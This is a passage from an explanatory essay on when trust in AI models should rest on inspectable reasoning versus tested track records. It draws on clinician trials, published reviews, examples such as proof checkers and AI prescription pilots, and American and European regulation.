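| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The predictions significantly reduced the clinicians' errors. Adding the explanations did not significantly change any measure in the table, although the clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better to copy its predictions. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Nothing was at stake, and the task was unfamiliar because sonographers normally measure the foetus instead of judging its age by eye.

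Individual results varied widely around the averages. When the explanations appeared, one participant went from agreeing with the model about half the time to almost always, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent. Depending on the participant, average error fell by as much as 7.1 days or rose by as much as 4.6. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who they would be. One participant wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. Another lost interest in the algorithm after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its predictions.

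### Reviews and surveys from 2026

Most studies in medical imaging find that explanations raise trust. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counted 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence, of which 24 found an increase and 7 found mixed effects. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and 4 found no significant change. However, some of these gains may come from the predictions rather than the explanations. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with "AI-assisted" diagnosis that included explanations, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of having a model at all. The trials with dermatologists and sonographers did separate them, and the predictions accounted for most of the improvement over working alone.

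Evidence that clinicians trust models to the right degree is scarcer. In another 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, only 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence, though many of the other 46 may not have tested for this. In one experiment the review describes, which varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. But 3 of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, also a review, likewise warns that persuasive heat maps can hide a model's failures and make clinicians overconfident.

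Some kinds of explanation have hardly been tested with people. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys medical-imaging models that compare new images with learned examples, as the foetal-age model does. It found only two studies that had tested these models' explanations with people, and only the foetal-age study had clinicians read images with and without the explanations. The survey recommends checking whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations than with predictions alone.

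Clinicians often say that understanding a model makes them trust it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79 percent of those surveyed agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while only 47 percent agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. Participants in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* mildly agreed, on average, that explanations had increased their trust. They agreed most about explanations that listed how much each feature had contributed. But people can be wrong about what affects them, as the stocking shoppers were. The sonographers reported no more trust after seeing the explanations than before.

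In interviews, clinicians mention both reasoning and performance as grounds for trust. Clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said that a system would earn their trust by agreeing with clinical reasoning and by running alongside their own judgement for a while. The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* valued explanations but said that trust grows with experience of consistent performance. The trials with clinicians described above could not show whether trust grows this way, because they recorded reactions to a new system over a few sessions. Nicolson and colleagues suggest longer studies to find out whether clinicians learn to use explanations better or adjust their trust over time.

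Researchers can test whether people's trust in a model is justified only when the right answer is known, even in a long trial. For example, a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, so researchers can count how often a dermatologist was right to follow the model. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that many real decisions have no such answer, because people are still working out their goals and options while they decide.

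## Which tasks call for matching reasoning

The traffic-sign and COVID networks suggest that a model should reason as people do when the stakes are high and that good results are enough when the stakes are low, though there are exceptions in both cases.

### Why stakes alone don't decide it

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems operate without providing explanations, even though a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, group them with programs that sort mail by postcode. They think explanations are unnecessary if bad results have no significant consequences, or if the problem is well studied and the system has been validated in real use. A rule based only on the harm a mistake could cause would leave out this second condition.

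Matching reasoning can also matter when little is at stake. A pupil learning long division needs a program that uses the method she is being taught, because a correct answer reached another way doesn't help her learn it. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) imagines a chess player who makes an excellent move because it makes the board look balanced. People shouldn't rely on his advice for the next move, although a record of a thousand wins would be a good reason to reconsider.

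Adding human effort to risk, as Jacovi and colleagues do, doesn't fix the rule. Their two measures indicate which tasks raise a question of trust, and they note that even an easy task can raise one if the stakes are high enough. But a user can't determine from these measures whether to rely on a model's reasoning or on its record.

Higher stakes increase the amount of evidence people need. If a mistake in one task does 10,000 times as much harm as a mistake in another, the first task's failure rate must be 10,000 times lower to keep the expected harm equal. By the rule of three, a test of 300 independent cases without a failure bounds the failure rate near 1 percent. If that is enough for the lower-stakes task, the higher-stakes task needs 3 million cases without a failure. If nobody can run a test that long, inspecting the model's reasoning becomes more valuable. Whether a long enough test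 is practical depends on the task, so stakes alone don't determine when a model's reasoning needs to be inspected.

### Whether people can check results soon and cheaply

A forecaster who uses a model to predict tomorrow's rain can rely on its track record much sooner than a doctor who uses one to predict heart attacks over the next ten years. The forecaster will have 365 results after a year, but the doctor must wait a decade for the first full set, and by then treatments may have changed.

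The effort required also affects whether users can check a model's answers. In the datasets that Jacovi and colleagues compared, average text length ranged from 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to 4,761 for articles about clinical trials. A user can check an answer about a sentence at a glance, but checking one about an article could take as long as doing the task herself.

Robbins gives card fraud as an example where a model's output is easy to check. When a model flags a purchase, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that the purchase was hers. He sees no reason to require explanations for the flags, since all that matters is whether the model works better than other methods.

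Some results never become available. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, it doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records show only how the model did on the people it accepted. The model could wrongly refuse thousands of good borrowers without any of them appearing in the records as an error.

Explanations can make an answer easier to check. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites two studies in which participants given explanations designed for this purpose relied less on wrong answers and performed better. Such an explanation doesn't have to describe how the model works. If a program draws a route through a maze, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall without knowing how the program found it.

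### Whether the range of cases is stable

A long record is useful only if future cases resemble past ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified, meaning that nobody can write down everything the system should do or avoid. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how unsure they are about a missile's location, but they can't do that for a situation nobody thought to include. Buijsman mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on the motorway because the software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

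The goal can also be incomplete. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a clinical system that chooses treatments to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking them. The system could score perfectly on its own measure while patients did badly, and more tests on that measure wouldn't reveal the problem. A doctor who saw which factors the system used might notice that adherence was missing.

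Explanations may also help people notice when a model gets worse. Buijsman reports a study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some got only answers, while others also got explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so when it began to make more mistakes.

Familiar reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will work on new cases. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. They suggest that doctors compare their patients with the people in the training data, which requires good records but no explanation of the model. This comparison works for recorded characteristics, such as age, but it wouldn't have revealed that a network was reading the metal markers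 on X-rays.

### Whether a person combines the output with other knowledge

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They concluded that the arguments for explainability count strongly against opaque systems that decide by themselves, mainly because people have a right to understand and appeal decisions about them. They found the same arguments unconvincing against opaque systems that only advise a clinician, who can still give reasons for her decision.

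They offer a dilemma about treatment advice. If a clinician has other knowledge to combine with a model's recommendation, an explanation may help her, but she can use the recommendation without one. If she has no other knowledge, she can't assess the explanation and must rely on the model's track record anyway. But a clinician who knows nothing that favours one treatment over another may still know that the patient's bed number is a bad reason for choosing either, so she can sometimes assess an explanation.

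Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring explanations can't improve the best possible performance. If $E$ is the set of explainable models, $A$ is the set of all models and $P(f)$ is the performance of model $f$, then

$$\max_{f\in E}P(f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in A}P(f)$$

because $E$ is part of $A$. This is true, but developers choose between models they have managed to build, and the best model they can find may be an explainable one. The formula also leaves out the person who uses the model.

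Buijsman cites experiments that show how much that person matters. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with a model that was 86 percent accurate, because they usually kept their first answer when the model disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85 percent accurate model put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one.

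Standard explanations have done little to solve this, as Buijsman admits. He suggests changing the model's role so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. For example, one system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who bases it on the test results.

This is a good way to use an opaque model, but the model still has to be evaluated. If it never suggests the test that would have revealed the disease, the doctor can give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

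### Whether someone affected is owed reasons

Robbins thinks that whether an explanation is owed depends on the decision, not on who makes it. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to say why, but if she suddenly starts to dance, "I don't know" is a fine answer. He applies the same standard to AI. A refused loan calls for an explanation whether a banker or a program refused it, but a chess move doesn't.

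Babic and colleagues agree, and give three reasons for requiring justifications. A justification is a check on power because others can challenge it. It also makes a society reflect on its policies and shows respect for the person who loses out. But they see no point in justifying each prediction of a high-speed share-trading system.

Whether someone is owed an explanation can depend on the decision. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose model scores incoming claims. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically, and an employee examines the rest without seeing any AI advice. Hardly anyone asks why an insurer paid a claim, and a refusal always comes from a person who can explain it.

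The arrangement could still be unfair. If the model sent most claims from one district to the employee, people there would wait longer for their money, even if she eventually paid them all. The scheme wouldn't entitle them to an explanation, because no one had refused their claims. The insurer would have to compare waiting times between districts to find the problem.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that what people want from a right to explanation is difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Outcomes can show that a lender treats groups fairly, but they don't help a man whose income the lender recorded incorrectly. He needs to know which facts affected the decision, though the model doesn't have to weigh them as a loan officer would.

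### Whether people have sound expectations

To judge a model by its reasoning, people must know what good reasoning for the task looks like. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

People usually know some of what a task requires, but not all of it. A dermatologist knows that an irregular border is evidence of melanoma and that a pen mark isn't, but she can't write a program that finds irregular borders in photographs. A bank may know that race must not affect a loan decision without knowing how to combine the factors it may consider.

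People can enforce partial knowledge of this kind before a model makes any decisions. The checker that Bouzinier and colleagues built for genetic rules blocks prohibited kinds of evidence, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the rules. They describe their aim as "formalize, validate, trust", rather than explaining a decision until someone understands it. Their method requires sound expectations about which evidence to allow, but not about how to weigh it.

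If people have no sound expectations, testing is the only reasonable ground for trust, even if the stakes are high and tests are slow.

### Reading what doctors can't see

*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye. The networks told men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known that such photographs showed a person's sex. They also predicted which patients would have a major cardiac event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator.

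When networks predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, there was no human reasoning to match, but the predictions were easy to check against patients' records. Requiring familiar reasoning would have meant rejecting a correct result. Doctors did have some expectations, for example that the evidence should come from the eye and not from a label at the edge of the photograph. The explanation maps often highlighted blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This suggests that the networks used the eye itself, but doesn't show which features of those areas they relied on.

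Heart disease is harder, because the outcome takes years to appear and a doctor will combine the prediction with other facts. The networks could also estimate age and blood pressure from the photographs, so part of the predicted risk may come from facts the doctor already has. If she raises the estimate because her patient is old, she may count his age twice. She needs to know how much the network's prediction adds to the standard calculator, which researchers can measure. She doesn't need the network to read a retina as she would, which is impossible here.

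### A proof that a computer has checked

Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if a small core program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. An AI could find the proof by a method no mathematician would use, or after a million failed attempts, and the theorem would be equally certain. This holds even for a theorem that lives might depend on, such as the theorem that a flight-control program never divides by zero.

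A proof checker verifies every step quickly and with little computation, so people don't need to extrapolate from past cases. They have to trust the checker, but not the model that wrote the proof.

People who use a proof checker also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who forgot this could state a different theorem from the one she intended, and the checker would accept a valid proof of it. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

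Mathematicians may still want a proof they can follow, because they hope to learn from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding among the purposes that call for explanation. The proof's reasoning matters for that purpose, even though the theorem's truth doesn't depend on it.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

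The physician trusts the AI mostly because of its record. She checks whether its choices match her own judgement, though they could match for different reasons. This approach is reasonable here because the treatments go on the skin, the list of them is short, and a patient can see within weeks or months whether her acne is improving.

These checks give limited assurance, though. If the physician found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes would be about 3 percent. After 500 cases without one, it would be about 0.6 percent, provided the cases were independent and the AI stayed the same. The weekly sample gives weaker protection. If the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, a software change makes 1 percent of its prescriptions wrong, and the physician checks 20 each week, she has an 18 percent chance of seeing a mistake in the first week. After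 ten weeks her chance is 87 percent, but by then about 100 patients have had the wrong prescription.

The AI's reasons would help most with unusual patients. A rash may look like acne but be something else, and doctors avoid some acne treatments during pregnancy. A short record of what the AI asked and which facts it used would let a reviewer see whether it had considered these possibilities, even if it didn't reason like a dermatologist.

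In December 2025, Utah launched a pilot that lets AI renew prescriptions after a human doctor has issued the first one. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot uses AI from the company Doctronic and covers 190 common drugs. According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, clinicians define the rules, regulators approve them, and the system logs every decision for later review. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before full automation. If they found no serious mistakes among the 250, the upper bound on their rate for that class would be about 1.2 percent.

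### Small decisions made millions of times

Each mistake Robbins's fraud detector makes is merely annoying, but the mistakes can add up. Suppose a bank has 10 million customers who each make 100 purchases a year, and its model wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of those purchases, or one million a year. If each one takes ten minutes to sort out, customers lose about 167,000 hours a year.

If the errors are spread evenly, each customer has a purchase blocked about once in ten years, and hardly anyone will care. But if they all fall on the same 100,000 people, each of them has ten purchases blocked a year. Those people have a serious complaint, even though no single decision was serious and the bank's average error rate is the same.

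The harm comes from the pattern, so explaining one blocked purchase wouldn't reveal much. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanations, which cover a single decision, from global ones, which cover a system's general behavior and can be more useful for detecting bias. The bank could learn even more by counting errors for each customer. This is easy because a million errors a year give precise rates even for small groups.

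Robbins also considers a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 percent of the time, against 73 percent for human operators, and he says it can't cause harm because any case it misses would have been missed without it. That assumes the operator keeps listening as carefully as before. Suppose the percentages are the shares of cardiac arrests detected. Out of 100 arrests, the operator and program might both detect 68, the program alone 25, the operator alone 5, and neither of them 2. If the operator came to rely entirely on the program, 25 more callers would get help but 5 would lose it. The program would still be well worth using, but it would cause some harm, and more with every call centre that adopted it. A trial could measure that harm, whereas explaining the program's verdict on each call would take time the operator doesn't have.

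### What American law asks for

Under American law, who has to test a model depends partly on whether its reasoning can be reviewed. Since 2016, software that advises clinicians has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also work with medical information, support a professional's decision, and let her independently review the basis of its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

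*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 29 January, explains what clinicians need to review a software recommendation independently. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. None of this requires the software to reason like a clinician. Much of the information concerns testing, so a clinician who reviews the "basis" of a recommendation is partly reviewing how well the software has performed in tests.

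The FDA's examples involve several of the features discussed in the debate over explanation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that also uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established remains a regulated device, as does software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. According to the guidance, clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is critical and urgent.

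The example with genetic variants comes closest to requiring familiar reasoning, since it favours evidence that the medical community already accepts. But it restricts only the inputs, and software that fails the test loses an exemption and comes under the FDA's oversight of devices rather than being banned. A model that reads retinas or X-rays is a device because it analyses images, no matter how well it explains its output.

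### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires grounds that people can use and review. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must include information such as their accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and override it.

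Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems on a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. A diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device isn't on that list, so a refused borrower may have a right under this article that a misdiagnosed patient lacks.

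Under the Act's original timetable, the rules were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, addresses some of the same issues. Blackman and Veerapen note that its clearest mention of a right to explanation is in a non-binding recital. But in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that people can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in an automated decision. The court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling someone how different data would have changed the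 result might be. A lender could give that explanation even if its model reasoned very differently from a loan officer.
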